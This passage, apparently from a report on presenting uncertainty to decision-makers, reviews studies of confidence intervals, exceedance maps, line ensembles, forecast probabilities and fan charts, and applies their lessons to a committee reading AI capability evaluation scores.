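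Staying close to the first answer was sometimes reasonable. The first question left emissions after 2030 open and the second fixed them, so a careful person could give different answers for reasons unrelated to the chart. Someone who knew of scientific disputes about the models could reasonably discount their projections. The spread of the 30 models is also not a posterior distribution, because the models share many assumptions and could all be wrong in the same direction. But respondents were asked for probabilities based on the projections, and the students, who had similar starting beliefs, followed the projections more closely.

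The experiment did not compare an average shown with a range to an average shown alone, which is the comparison that matters most for credible intervals. All three charts included the 90% range. The results show that adding the individual models to a range can shift people's beliefs further, but not what effect the range itself had. Bosetti and colleagues measured beliefs about temperature and did not ask whether anyone would change a pledge.

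### Line ensembles for species trends

Ecologists usually draw a species' trend as a line with an error band, often a 95% confidence or credible interval for each year. Pescott, Stroh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Simple methods for improving the communication of uncertainty in species’ temporal trends* that few ecologists have examined this habit. Readers may take everything outside the band to be impossible. They also tend to focus on the central line, and they may not notice that a falling line and a rising line can both fit inside the same band.

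Pescott and colleagues draw 100 faint lines instead. Their example uses plant records from the Botanical Society of Britain and Ireland, with an estimate for each of four periods of how widely a species occurs, and a standard deviation for each estimate. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random value for each period from its estimate and standard deviation.
2. Fit a straight line through the four values.
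3. Repeat this 100 times and plot all the lines.
4. Sort the lines by slope into strong decline, moderate decline, stable, moderate increase and strong increase, and show the number in each class as a bar chart.

For a Bayesian model, the analyst can skip the first two steps and take 100 draws of the trend directly from the posterior. The bar chart then shows, as counts out of 100, roughly the same information as the traffic-light probabilities for the Bardi Jawi fish. It has the same weakness, because the result depends on where the analyst sets the limits between classes. Pescott and colleagues chose theirs after looking at the trends of about 1,700 plants, and they advise others to choose limits that suit their own data and audience.

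A hundred lines are also too few to show a rare outcome reliably. If a steep decline has a probability of 1%, the chance that none of the 100 lines shows it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This matters little for most plants. But if the lines showed a dangerous capability in an AI model, the committee might care most about the rare outcome, and would need more draws or the probability itself.

Drawing more lines on a plot can't correct for bad data. The plot for bog pondweed shows a clear increase, with little uncertainty, but botanists don't believe it because recorders between 1930 and 1969 probably identified the species differently from later ones. Pescott and colleagues therefore add a coloured bar to warn readers of the risk of bias, which a credible interval can't do. They borrowed the bar from medical reviews, and colour it red for bog pondweed. Experts judge the rating by the worst problem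 they find.

Pescott and colleagues support line ensembles by citing other researchers' experiments, in which untrained viewers judged trends better with plots of possible outcomes than with conventional displays. Some of those plots were animations rather than fixed sets of lines. For the bar chart, they cite work on bus arrival times, which suggests that people estimate probabilities more consistently from a few categories than from a nearly smooth curve.

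Pescott and colleagues also cite research on teaching probability with counts. The Institute of Medicine describes an example in which 24 doctors had to work out how far to trust a positive result from a cancer screening test. One got it right when given percentages, and 16 did when given counts of patients. The doctors had to combine several probabilities, while a reader of the plant chart only has to compare the heights of five bars, so counts may help that reader much less. Pescott and colleagues did not test their charts on botanists or anyone else.

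### Exceedance maps for the Burdekin catchment

Soil from grazing land in Queensland's Upper Burdekin catchment washes down the river towards the Great Barrier Reef. *Making management decisions in the face of uncertainty* (Kuhnert, Pagendam and colleagues, 2018) proposes maps of exceedance probabilities to help governments decide which parts of the catchment to repair and where to measure next.

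*Vizumap* (Lucchesi, Kuhnert and Wikle, 2021) describes how to make such maps with free software. The estimates come from a multilevel Bayesian model that combines measurements of sediment and river flow with a simulation of the catchment. For each small area, the software calculates the probability that the sediment concentration exceeds a threshold of concern, 837 milligrams per litre, and the map colours the area by that probability. *A Data- and Task- Oriented Design Framework for Bivariate Communication of Uncertainty* (Sabburg, Woodley and Mengersen, 2021) reports that Kuhnert and colleagues also used a higher threshold of 2,204 milligrams per litre.

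Suppose two areas each have an estimate of 700, with standard deviations of 100 and 300. A map of the estimates would show both below the threshold of 837. If the posteriors are roughly normal, the probability of exceeding the threshold is about 9% in the first area and 32% in the second. A manager who is given these probabilities and uses a cut-off of 20% would repair only the second area, without having to work out the probabilities from an interval.

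The drawback is that one colour now stands for two things. An area with an estimate of exactly 837 has a probability of about 50% whether scientists have measured it for years or hardly at all. According to Sabburg and colleagues, Kuhnert and colleagues wanted the maps to show both where pollution is worst and where more data would help. The probability alone is a poor guide to the second. Sabburg and colleagues map the estimate and its relative uncertainty separately, and prefer a version that puts a black pattern over a coloured background. They chose it by applying design principles and making their own comparison of the maps.

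Lucchesi and colleagues offer three other kinds of map, including one that breaks uncertain areas into pixels that can flicker. Kuhnert and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of ways to communicate with decision-makers, and the software article reports no test with catchment managers. Kuhnert, Nelson and colleagues have since put the four kinds of map into an app, VizumApp. The app should make the maps easier to use, but it doesn't show whether they help managers choose better places to repair.

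### Tests of threshold probabilities on users

Some user evidence for exceedance probabilities comes from a different problem, mapping selenium in grain. Many people in Ethiopia and Malawi get too little of this nutrient, which they obtain largely from grain. In *Communicating uncertainties in spatial predictions of grain micronutrient concentration*, Chagumaira, Chimungu, Milne and colleagues (2021) showed five kinds of map to 61 agronomists, soil scientists and health specialists. Two showed general uncertainty at each location, one as a variance and the other as a 95% prediction interval. The other three showed the probability that the grain's selenium concentration was on one side of a nutritional threshold of 38 micrograms per kilogram, as a plain number, with calibrated phrases, or with rows of small symbols.

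The participants preferred the threshold probabilities to the general measures. They ranked the maps with phrases and symbols highest, but their answers to interpretation questions gave no sign that these additions helped. The preference for probabilities is hard to reconcile with the vote in the UK trial, where probabilities came last. Perhaps people like probabilities less when the alternative is a box plot than when it is a map of variances.

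In *Stakeholder interpretation of probabilistic representations of uncertainty in spatial information*, Chagumaira, Nalivata and colleagues (2022) also showed specialists a series of probabilities and asked at which ones they would recommend an intervention, such as enriched fertiliser or food supplements. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the probability that the grain had too little selenium, and the others saw the probability that it had enough.

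People who read about a selenium deficiency intervened at a lower probability of deficiency than those who read about sufficient selenium. The wording should make no difference, because someone who would intervene when the probability of a deficiency is above 30% should also intervene when the probability of sufficient selenium is below 70%. Agronomists and health specialists also agreed more closely when the question was about a deficiency.

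Chagumaira and colleagues describe the same loss rule as in the release committee's case, and suggest that a group could use a formal procedure to agree on its cut-off in advance. Their result is a reason to agree on the wording at the same time, because a committee might be more cautious about a 22% chance that a model is dangerous than about a 78% chance that it is not.

This experiment did measure decisions, but every participant saw a probability, so it can't show whether they would have decided differently, or worse, with a map of the best estimates.

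### What counts as established practice

Environmental agencies routinely calculate uncertainty. Countries must quantify it for their emissions as far as they can, and the IPCC has a standard vocabulary for describing the results. It is less clear that the results reach decision-makers. The Institute of Medicine's committee reviewed EPA decisions on arsenic in drinking water, air pollution and mercury, and found that the agency had sometimes run many uncertainty analyses but often put them in appendices and did not always include the ranges in its summaries.

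Some of its tables do show confidence intervals. One lists an estimated 5,000 non-fatal heart attacks prevented in 2020 under a limit on fine particles (95% confidence interval 2,500 to 7,500) and 8,700 under a stricter limit (4,300 to 13,000). An official who sees only a summary without these ranges would not know that either figure could be off by half.

There is no standard display. UK emissions users wanted different displays depending on their profession and the task, and the plant and sediment researchers each proposed a new one because they were dissatisfied with the usual choice. The committee cites a review which found that most research on communicating probabilities consisted of small studies, often with students or volunteers. The Paris experiment is a reason for caution about relying on such studies.

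Environmental reporting therefore gives AI evaluators a precedent for calculating uncertainty and trying to show it to decision-makers. These four cases aren't evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions, because the UK trial measured opinions, the Paris experiment measured beliefs, and the line ensembles and Burdekin maps are proposals. Research on weather forecasts is a better source of that evidence, because researchers have given people forecasts with and without the uncertainty and compared their choices.

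## How development officials responded to confidence intervals

Development economists Vivalt and Coville (2023) came close to this kind of comparison in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, a study that included working policymakers. They randomly varied the width of confidence intervals, then measured what people believed and how they divided money between programmes. They interviewed 400 people by video call and at events and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which finance projects in developing countries. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies. Two fifths were practitioners, mostly staff of the banks and of aid agencies, and the rest were researchers.

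Senior policymakers often have no time to read evaluations and rely on people like the participants to brief them. Many of the participants were attending week-long workshops where officials and researchers planned trials of the officials' own programmes, so they probably cared more about evidence than most officials do. If they have trouble with intervals, other officials probably do too.

### Measuring beliefs before and after a result

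An interviewer described two hypothetical programmes, one that gave cash to families and one that provided school meals. School enrolment was already 90%, so neither programme could raise it by more than 10 percentage points. Participants gave a best guess of each programme's effect, then used sliders to spread probability over up to 15 bins, each covering a small range of possible effects. This gave Vivalt and Coville a full prior distribution for each person, with a mean and a variance.

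Participants then saw a bar chart of results from two studies, which the interviewer asked them to treat as replications of the same programme. One result was 2 points from the participant's best guess, and the other was 1 point from it on the opposite side. Someone who had guessed 2 points saw either 1 and 4 (good news) or 0 and 3 (bad news). Chance also determined whether the chart had no intervals, narrow ones (2 points either side) or wide ones (3 points either side). Participants filled in the bins again, which gave their posterior distribution. In all, 378 people provided 753 pairs of priors and posteriors.

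### The weight that a result deserves

If the prior and the error in the new result are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule moves the mean like this:

new mean = old mean + k × (result − old mean)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the new result)

The updating weight k is 0 for someone who ignores the result and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Partial pooling uses the same formula, which gave the task family with 10 attempts a weight of 0.29.

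An official's prior might have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so a variance of 4. If the new result has a standard error of 1, k is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the standard error is 2.5, k is 4/(4 + 6.25), or 0.39. An official who expected an effect of 2 points and sees a result of 5 should move to 4.4 if the standard error is 1, but only to 3.2 if it is 2.5.

Variance neglect means that the gap between these weights is too small. In the example, the gap should be 0.41. An official who used weights of 0.65 and 0.55 would move to about 4.0 after the precise result, which is too little, or 3.7 after the imprecise one, which is too much. Vivalt points out in *Variance neglect*, a blog post about the experiment, that people can show this bias without ignoring intervals altogether.

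The formula assumes the result is new data. A pooled estimate from a multilevel model already includes the analyst's prior, so a reader who shares that prior should adopt the estimate unchanged, because averaging it with their own view would count the prior twice.

### How strong the evidence of variance neglect is

Vivalt and Coville calculated the k that each person used and the k that Bayes' rule required, given that person's prior. They then tested whether the difference depended on the width of the intervals. They ran the test three times, with different rules about which answers to include.

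| Answers included | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k from 0 to 1 | 206 | Gap between weights 0.12 too small (statistically significant) |
| k from −0.5 to 1.5 | 256 | Gap 0.07 too small (not significant) |
| All values of k | 349 | Points the other way (not significant) |

A shortfall of 0.12 would be large. For someone with a prior variance of 1.4, the value Vivalt and Coville use in their simulations, the weights for the narrow and wide intervals should differ by about 0.18, so the shortfall would leave a difference of only about 0.06.

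But this result depends on dropping many answers. Only 55% of the estimates of k lay between 0 and 1, and the others came from people who had moved away from the evidence or gone beyond it. Some of this was probably noise, because the two results on the chart averaged only half a point from the person's best guess, and an error of a quarter of a point with the sliders could therefore change k by 0.5. Dropping people because of their k also selects them by the quantity being tested.

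The evidence from officials and researchers is therefore weak on its own, but it is more credible because the same test on about 1,000 online workers gave a significant result all three times.

Vivalt and Coville also simulated what would happen to someone with the typical biases who read six studies of a programme, a common number in development economics. This reader's 95% credible interval would be 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than the 3.2-point interval of a Bayesian with the same prior. The body of the paper mistakenly applies the 31% to the variance, but *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025), a set of slides for the World Bank, correctly applies it to the interval. The biased reader would also expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1, mainly because people gave more weight to good news than to bad.

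The 31% measures overconfidence, which isn't quite the same as variance neglect. The simulation represents the bias by subtracting a constant, about 1, from the variance of every new result. In the example above, this would raise the two weights from 0.80 and 0.39 to about 1.00 and 0.43. The simulated reader trusts every result too much, but the gap between the weights grows from 0.41 to 0.57, whereas variance neglect should shrink it. The simulation therefore can't make up for the weakness of the direct test.

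Policymakers did not differ detectably from researchers in either bias, but the study included so few policymakers that it could have missed a substantial difference. The comparison of policymakers with online workers had a standard error of 0.14, larger than the 0.12 shortfall.

The groups did differ in their priors. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. A reader who is already confident has less reason to care about an interval's width. If the official in the example had a prior standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, the weights on the two results would be 0.20 and 0.04, and neither would change the official's mind much. Overconfidence may therefore be a bigger obstacle than misread intervals, as it may have been for some policymakers at the Paris climate conference.

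### What wide intervals did to spending

The allocation task gave a very different impression. In it, 308 survey participants divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Vivalt and Coville promised to pick one participant's answer at random and spend real money accordingly, and they later did.

All participants saw the same result for school meals. For cash transfers, they saw two real estimates, either 1 and 4 points or 2 and 5 points, with intervals that extended either 2 or 5 points on each side. On average, participants gave 36% of the money to cash transfers, 34% to school meals and 29% to research.

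Wide intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 points and raised the share for research by 5.7 points. Both effects were statistically significant, which means the officials did not completely neglect the intervals. Seeing the higher pair of estimates raised the share for cash transfers by 7.1 points, so the width of the intervals mattered about as much as an extra percentage point of enrolment.

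One possible reason for the contrast is that the intervals differed more in this task. The variance of the wide ones was about six times that of the narrow ones, compared with just over twice in the belief task. Another is that participants could respond to an uncertain result by putting money into research, which is an obvious choice and didn't require them to work out how far to move a probability distribution.

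The officials may also have used a shortcut, checking only whether each interval included zero. The wide intervals for both cash transfer estimates included zero, but the narrow interval for the higher estimate in each pair did not. Someone using this shortcut would have favoured cash transfers when the intervals were narrow, without otherwise considering precision.

A later experiment makes this shortcut more plausible. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked 172 policymakers and practitioners to choose repeatedly between two programmes. The estimated effects were 0, 5 or 10 points, with intervals extending either 1 or 10 points on each side. Practitioners would accept an effect about 6 points smaller for a narrow interval. Policymakers would accept one only 1.4 points smaller, which was indistinguishable from zero, but would give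 up 5.4 points for a local expert's recommendation. The general preference for narrow intervals disappeared once Vivalt and colleagues accounted for whether each result was statistically significant, though they had not designed the experiment to test this.

Checking only whether an interval includes zero ignores most of the information in it. A release committee would do the same if it checked only whether the interval crossed the danger threshold.

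The allocation task also can't show that people spent the money better, because there was no correct division to compare their answers with. Moving funds to research when results are imprecise is sensible if the research could change a later decision. Bayes' rule implies that a higher estimate should increase funding by less when its interval is wide. Vivalt and Coville found no sign of this effect, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

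### Why sample sizes and extra ranges worked better

Vivalt and Coville used a warm-up question about temperature to test whether more detail would change how people used a result. Participants saw historical data in one of four forms: an estimate alone, an estimate with a confidence interval, those two plus an interquartile range (the range that holds the middle half of the values), or all three plus the minimum and maximum. Adding the confidence interval made almost no difference to k. Adding the interquartile range raised k by about 0.08, and adding the minimum and maximum raised it little more.

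Larger updates aren't necessarily better, and Vivalt and Coville do not compare these answers with Bayes' rule. But the interquartile range plausibly helped because it shows directly how closely the values cluster around the middle. A reader who has only a 95% interval may picture them as more evenly spread than they are. In other tests that Vivalt describes in the blog post, people who saw one range and had to work out another, such as the interquartile range from a 95% interval, made the small ranges too wide and the large ones too narrow.

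The evidence for sample sizes comes from a game in which 877 online workers guessed the effect of a programme and could bid tokens for the result of a study. Their bids show how much they valued precision. The three descriptions of each result contained equivalent information. The table gives the average bids for the most and least precise results on offer.

| How the workers learned the precision | Bid for the most precise result | Bid for the least precise result | Difference |
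|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| 99% confidence interval | 24.0 | 18.5 | 5.5 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| What a Bayesian would bid | 39.8 | 4.9 | 34.9 |

Reporting sample sizes more than doubled the difference between the bids, though it was still only about a third of what it should have been. The workers also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval, even though the 99% interval was just a wider range calculated from the same data. They apparently took "99%" as a sign of a better study. A sample size is easier to read because a bigger number is better and there is no confidence level to misinterpret. Credible intervals could cause the same confusion, since the analyst can choose to report 90%, 95% or 99%.

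Sample size is a good guide only if each observation adds about as much information as the last, which was not true of extra videos in the Bardi Jawi fish surveys. Evaluators who report a sample size should therefore give both the number of tasks and the number of attempts.

### How education officials used estimates and explanations

American officials also value large studies, at least when they don't know the results. In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) asked 2,079 people in state and local education agencies to choose between pairs of studies on charter schools (publicly funded schools that run independently of the local district) based on which would be more useful for a decision. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 students made officials 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study, and using ten sites instead of one added 14.0 points.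 In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found that Brazilian mayors also valued studies with larger samples more.

The preference was much weaker when officials could see the results. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 American local officials to compare programmes described by 15 features, including effect size. Officials were 28 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added only 3.2 points, and a statistically significant result added 4.2 points over an insignificant one. The study presented significance sometimes as a 95% interval and sometimes in words or as a p-value, so the 4.2 points don't measure the effect of intervals alone.

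The officials also rated programmes with large effects as better evaluated, although the size of the effect was unrelated to the quality of the study. They seem to know that large studies are more reliable, but to give this little weight when they see an impressive number. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, so the exact figures may not hold for local officials in general. Still, a committee that reads an AI evaluation always sees the score, so its position is closer to that of these officials than to that of Nakajima's.

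Nakajima ran a second experiment on how estimates change beliefs. Officials predicted how much charter schools in one urban district would raise maths scores, by choosing three possible effects and giving each a probability. They then received one of the following at random:

- no information
- a forecast from other policymakers of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.12
- an estimate from researchers of 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% range from 0.16 to 0.34
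- the researchers' estimate with a short explanation of how they had obtained it, using lotteries for school places

Officials gave the policymakers' forecast a weight of about 25% and the researchers' estimate about 35%, with or without the explanation. The researchers' range implies a standard error of about 0.05. If officials had treated that as the uncertainty about this district, even someone with a prior standard deviation of 0.2 should have given the estimate a weight of about 95%, and the officials' priors were on average much wider than that. Some caution was reasonable, because the estimate was an average for urban charter schools and the district could have been unusual.

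Six weeks later, the weight officials gave the researchers' estimate had fallen to 7% among those who had seen only the number and its range, but was 20% among those who had also read the explanation. An interval alone may therefore have little influence on a committee that meets weeks after reading a report, and a few sentences on how the testers obtained the result might help more. But every estimate in Nakajima's experiment came with a range, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the range itself.

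The information had no detectable effect on policy advice. In the later survey, officials ranked the most pressing issues for their own agency, and those who had read the explanation did not rank charter schools significantly higher than those who had not. This is a demanding test because someone can learn that charter schools work and still think other problems are more urgent. Evidence can change policy when the action is simple. When Hjort and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to use them.

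### Aids that turn evidence into a decision

Officials may also struggle with evidence that contains no statistical uncertainty. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested 191 mostly senior US federal employees from 22 agencies. Each employee read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The descriptions stated how many people the programme reached, what kind of outcome it changed and how long the effects lasted. Toma and Bell measured impact as the number of people helped multiplied by the years of benefit.

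The elasticity of the officials' valuations was 0.33, meaning that a 1% increase in a programme's impact raised the value they placed on it by about 0.33%. The elasticity would have been 1 if they had valued programmes in proportion to impact. Instead, they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much.

Toma and Bell tried two aids. One showed a strong and a weak version of the same programme side by side, which raised the elasticity by 0.26. The other was a calculator that converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped, which raised it by 0.20. With either aid, officials valued a programme with ten times the impact between three and four times as highly. The aids worked mainly by lowering the value that officials put on weak programmes.

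An elasticity of 1 isn't necessarily correct, because officials may have good reasons to value things other than impact. But the calculator only put numbers from the description in a more convenient form, which should have made no difference if the low elasticity had come entirely from the officials' preferences. Officials who were more certain of their answers were also more sensitive to impact, which suggests that the others had trouble turning the information into a value.

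A release committee that has to turn an interval into a decision faces a problem similar to the one Toma and Bell studied, although they did not test intervals. An exceedance probability next to an agreed cut-off would help the committee, much as the calculator helped the federal officials. The committee would probably need this help every time, because officials who had used one of the aids were no more sensitive to impact when they later judged a programme without it.

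## Public experiments on error bars, forecast ranges and trust

Some officials would rather have no ranges. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told a meeting of weather scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar complaint in 2024 about the Bank of England's fan charts, which showed inflation forecasts as shaded bands spreading out around a central line. He thought the charts added little useful information and recommended dropping them, according to *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026).

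Researchers have tested ways of showing uncertainty with students, online workers and visitors to the BBC News website. Some displays improved people's choices, some changed little except how confident people said they were, and some misled them.

### Error bars that mislead

An interval for an average can be very narrow even when individual results vary widely. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) uses a game based on this difference. A player slides a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent and can pay to rent a better boulder. The standard boulder slides 100 metres on average and the better one 104 metres, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres.

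Suppose someone measures 1,000 slides of each. The standard error of each average is

15.3 / √1,000 ≈ 0.5 metres

The 95% confidence intervals for the two boulders' mean slide distances run from about 99 to 101 metres and from 103 to 105 metres, so they do not overlap on the chart. The 95% prediction intervals for a single slide run from 70 to 130 metres and from 74 to 134 metres, and overlap almost completely. Measuring more slides would narrow the confidence intervals but not the prediction intervals. The difference between one slide of each boulder has a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 15.3 × √2, or about 22 metres, so the better boulder slides farther only 57% of the time.

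Hofman and colleagues showed about 2,350 American online workers one of the two charts each, and analysed the 1,743 who passed an attention check. The winner of the game would receive 250 "Ice Dollars". The better boulder is worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50), or 17.5 Ice Dollars, to a player who cares only about the average payout.

| | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct answer |
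|---|---|---|---|
| Average price offered for the better boulder | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Average estimate of the chance of winning with it | 86% | 67% | 57% |

For the price, the gap between the groups was 0.57 standard deviations of the individual answers. For the chance of winning, it was 1.29, which is very large for a change of error bars. Captions that described both kinds of interval reduced these gaps to 0.36 and 0.40. With a nearly flat prior, a credible interval for the average would look the same as the confidence interval and probably mislead people in the same way.

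A second experiment, which analysed data from 1,830 people, helps explain the mistake. Participants drew the distribution of slides they expected from each boulder. Their averages were about right whichever chart they had seen, but those who had seen confidence intervals drew distributions with a standard deviation of only about 11 metres. They had mistaken a precise estimate of the average for a predictable outcome. Stretching the axis to fit individual slides lowered the average offer from 88 to 70 Ice Dollars. Prediction intervals lowered it to 52, and an animation of random slides lowered it to 49. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three further experiments suggesting that even experts make this mistake.

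People who saw prediction intervals were misled less than those who saw confidence intervals, but they still offered about three times what the boulder was worth. The set-up may have contributed to the high offers, because the price slider started at 250 and participants received a flat fee, so offering too much cost them nothing. Participants also underestimated how much a better boulder improved their chances of winning. When the true chance rose from 57% to 76%, the average estimate rose by 10 points among people who saw prediction intervals and by 3 points among those who saw confidence intervals.

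The game also asks about a single slide, which favours the prediction interval. If someone had measured only 20 slides of each boulder, each average would have a standard error of 3.4 metres, and nobody could be sure which boulder was better. The prediction intervals would still look almost the same. Hofman and colleagues accept that a policymaker may care more about the average over a large group than about one person's result. The release committee's threshold was for a true success rate, which is an average, so it needs the interval for the average. Someone who wants to know whether the next attempt will succeed needs the prediction interval. Readers of a benchmark score therefore have to find out which interval is reported.

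### Probabilities that improve choices

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied decisions with a known best answer. LeClerc gives a full account of the method. In one experiment, 304 students at the University of Washington played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, they could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Under the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the probability of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

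Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% cut-off. A third also saw the probability of freezing as a percentage, and a fourth saw it as a number of days out of 100. The forecasts were wrong by about 3 °F on average on half the nights, and by about 6.5 °F on the other half.

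LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, so that lucky gambles didn't count as good decisions. The table gives the results for the 150 students who received the more accurate forecasts first. The two error columns cover nights when the probability was close to the cut-off.

| Shown with the temperature | Average loss per night compared with the best choices | Salted when the probability was 10–16% | Failed to salt when it was 17–23% | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
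|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.2 |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.8 |

Students who saw a probability lost about a third less than those who saw only a temperature. This is the best evidence here against the claim that reporting uncertainty only adds noise, because the experiment measured the quality of choices and compared people with and without the information. Probabilities also limited the damage from bad forecasts. When the errors doubled and the risk of ice rose, students with probabilities salted more often, while those without them salted less.

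Among the other 134 students, who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the type of forecast made no significant difference to decisions or trust. The inaccurate early forecasts seem to have put them off the forecasts altogether, and a committee might similarly stop paying attention to a testing team whose first few results turn out wrong.

Probabilities also made one kind of decision worse. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students should have salted, but those who saw probabilities did so less often than the others. They apparently saw 20% as a low number. Among those who described using a cut-off, the average was 31% for students shown percentages and 27 days for students shown days out of 100. Only two of the 155 students who saw probabilities mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. This is worrying for the release committee, whose members could easily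 see their 22% chance of danger as small, even though it was well above their 10% cut-off.

No group did well in absolute terms. On LeClerc's figures, a student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have lost only about $38 a night compared with the best choices. The rewards may partly explain the poor results. Students received a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount that salting every night would leave. The safe strategy therefore earned no reward, and students weren't penalized for finishing below that amount. This encouraged everyone to gamble, but the same rule applied to all four groups, so the comparison between them is still fair.

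The advice was correct every time but didn't reduce losses significantly. LeClerc suspected that students distrusted it because nobody had explained the cut-off. In a second experiment with 169 students, some read the calculation and others read about the long-run benefits. Neither explanation reduced losses or increased trust. Near the cut-off, however, students given the advice alone or with the calculation made fewer errors than those given only a temperature (about 35% against 41%). A committee might give more weight to a cut-off it chose itself than to one supplied by a computer.

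*Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar experiment, in which University of Exeter students were paid for choosing the most probable temperature outcome. Students who saw the uncertainty did better on average, and were faster with a graph than with a table. This is weaker evidence about decisions, because the students were asked about probabilities that the forecast had given them.

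The road-salting students saw the probability of crossing a threshold, rather than a range of temperatures from which to work out the chance of ice. The experiment therefore supports giving a committee the exceedance probability, but provides much less evidence about giving it a 95% interval.

### Fan charts before and after a forecast error

The Bank of England's experiment examined what happens after a forecast turns out wrong. McMahon and colleagues first showed 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts six versions of an inflation forecast based on invented data. People found a single line easiest to understand, but half of the public thought it showed little uncertainty, though it contained no information about uncertainty. More than three quarters were willing to read a specific probability off it.

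The fan chart ranked second for ease. About half of the public and 80% of experts used it correctly to judge how likely inflation was to fall in a given range. The public did worse with a box plot (42%) and a plain 99% range (17%). The 17% slightly understates how well people read the plain range, because McMahon and colleagues consider a second answer defensible for that chart. Still, the plain range is the display most like the credible intervals in AI reports.

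The main experiment had four stages:

1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation figures and past forecasts. They predicted inflation for the next three years and gave a range for each year.
2. They saw the central bank's forecast, either as a line or as a fan chart that covered 70% or 90% of the possible outcomes, and could revise their answers.
3. They learned the first year's inflation, which missed the forecast by an amount that varied at random, and could revise again.
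4. They saw a new forecast in the same format and gave their final answers.

The paper's abstract reports a sample of 1,600 people, but the description of the design reports 1,600 observations. Each person completed two rounds, one with a line and one with a fan chart, so there may have been only about 800 people.

The share of third-year predictions within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast rose from 65% to 90% after the central bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after the error, and recovered to 84% after the new forecast. The table compares the fan chart with a line, and a minus sign means that predictions stayed closer to the best possible forecast with the fan chart. An "unlucky" error is one that moved inflation away from the bank's third-year forecast.

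| Stage | Effect of the fan chart on the average distance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| After the first forecast | +0.03 |
| After any error | −0.01 (not significant) |
| After an unlucky error | −0.05 |
| After a large unlucky error | −0.12 |
| After a large unlucky error that raised inflation | −0.25 |
| After the new forecast | +0.01 (not significant) |

McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, with a small disadvantage at the start and a much larger benefit after a bad miss. They put the benefit at about five times the disadvantage, but this uses the largest effect in the table, which applies only to the worst kind of error. After lucky errors, the fan chart seems to have left people about 0.03 points further away, which offsets much of the gain after unlucky ones. Averaged over all the errors in the experiment, the benefit was too small to detect. The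 paper also concludes that the benefit lasts after the new forecast, but none of the differences at that stage was statistically significant. A fan chart is therefore worth using if large upward misses are common or especially harmful, and otherwise makes little difference.

Staying close to the forecast was the right response in this experiment because a computer model generated both the inflation figures and the forecasts, and the forecasts were the best anyone could make. A testing team can't promise that its estimates are the best possible. If its model of the benchmark is biased, a display that keeps readers trusting its estimates after a miss could do harm.

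The fan chart changed people's stated uncertainty only slightly. McMahon and colleagues asked for bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value", and compared the width of each answer with the interquartile range of past inflation, 1.25 points. Between 65% and 75% of the answers were narrower than that range, even though it holds only half of past values. After the first forecast, the average width was about 0.79 of the interquartile range. Fan charts raised this ratio by 0.055 on average. The 90% fans raised it by about 0.10, and the 70% fans had no clear effect at that stage.

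If outcomes follow a normal distribution, a range that holds 95% of them is about 2.9 times as wide as the interquartile range. By that standard, even the 90% fans closed only about 5% of the gap between the ranges people gave and the ranges they should have given. The rewards may again partly explain this, since participants earned more for narrower ranges as long as the outcome fell inside. But people who saw a line were paid the same way, so the fan chart itself did have an effect, though a small one.

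The wider and narrower fan charts were equally good at keeping people close to the forecast after an unlucky error. McMahon and colleagues conclude that admitting uncertainty matters more for credibility than getting its exact size right. That may be enough for a central bank that wants to keep the public's confidence, but a release committee also needs the size to be right, because the chance that a model is over the threshold depends on it.

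### Numerical ranges and trust

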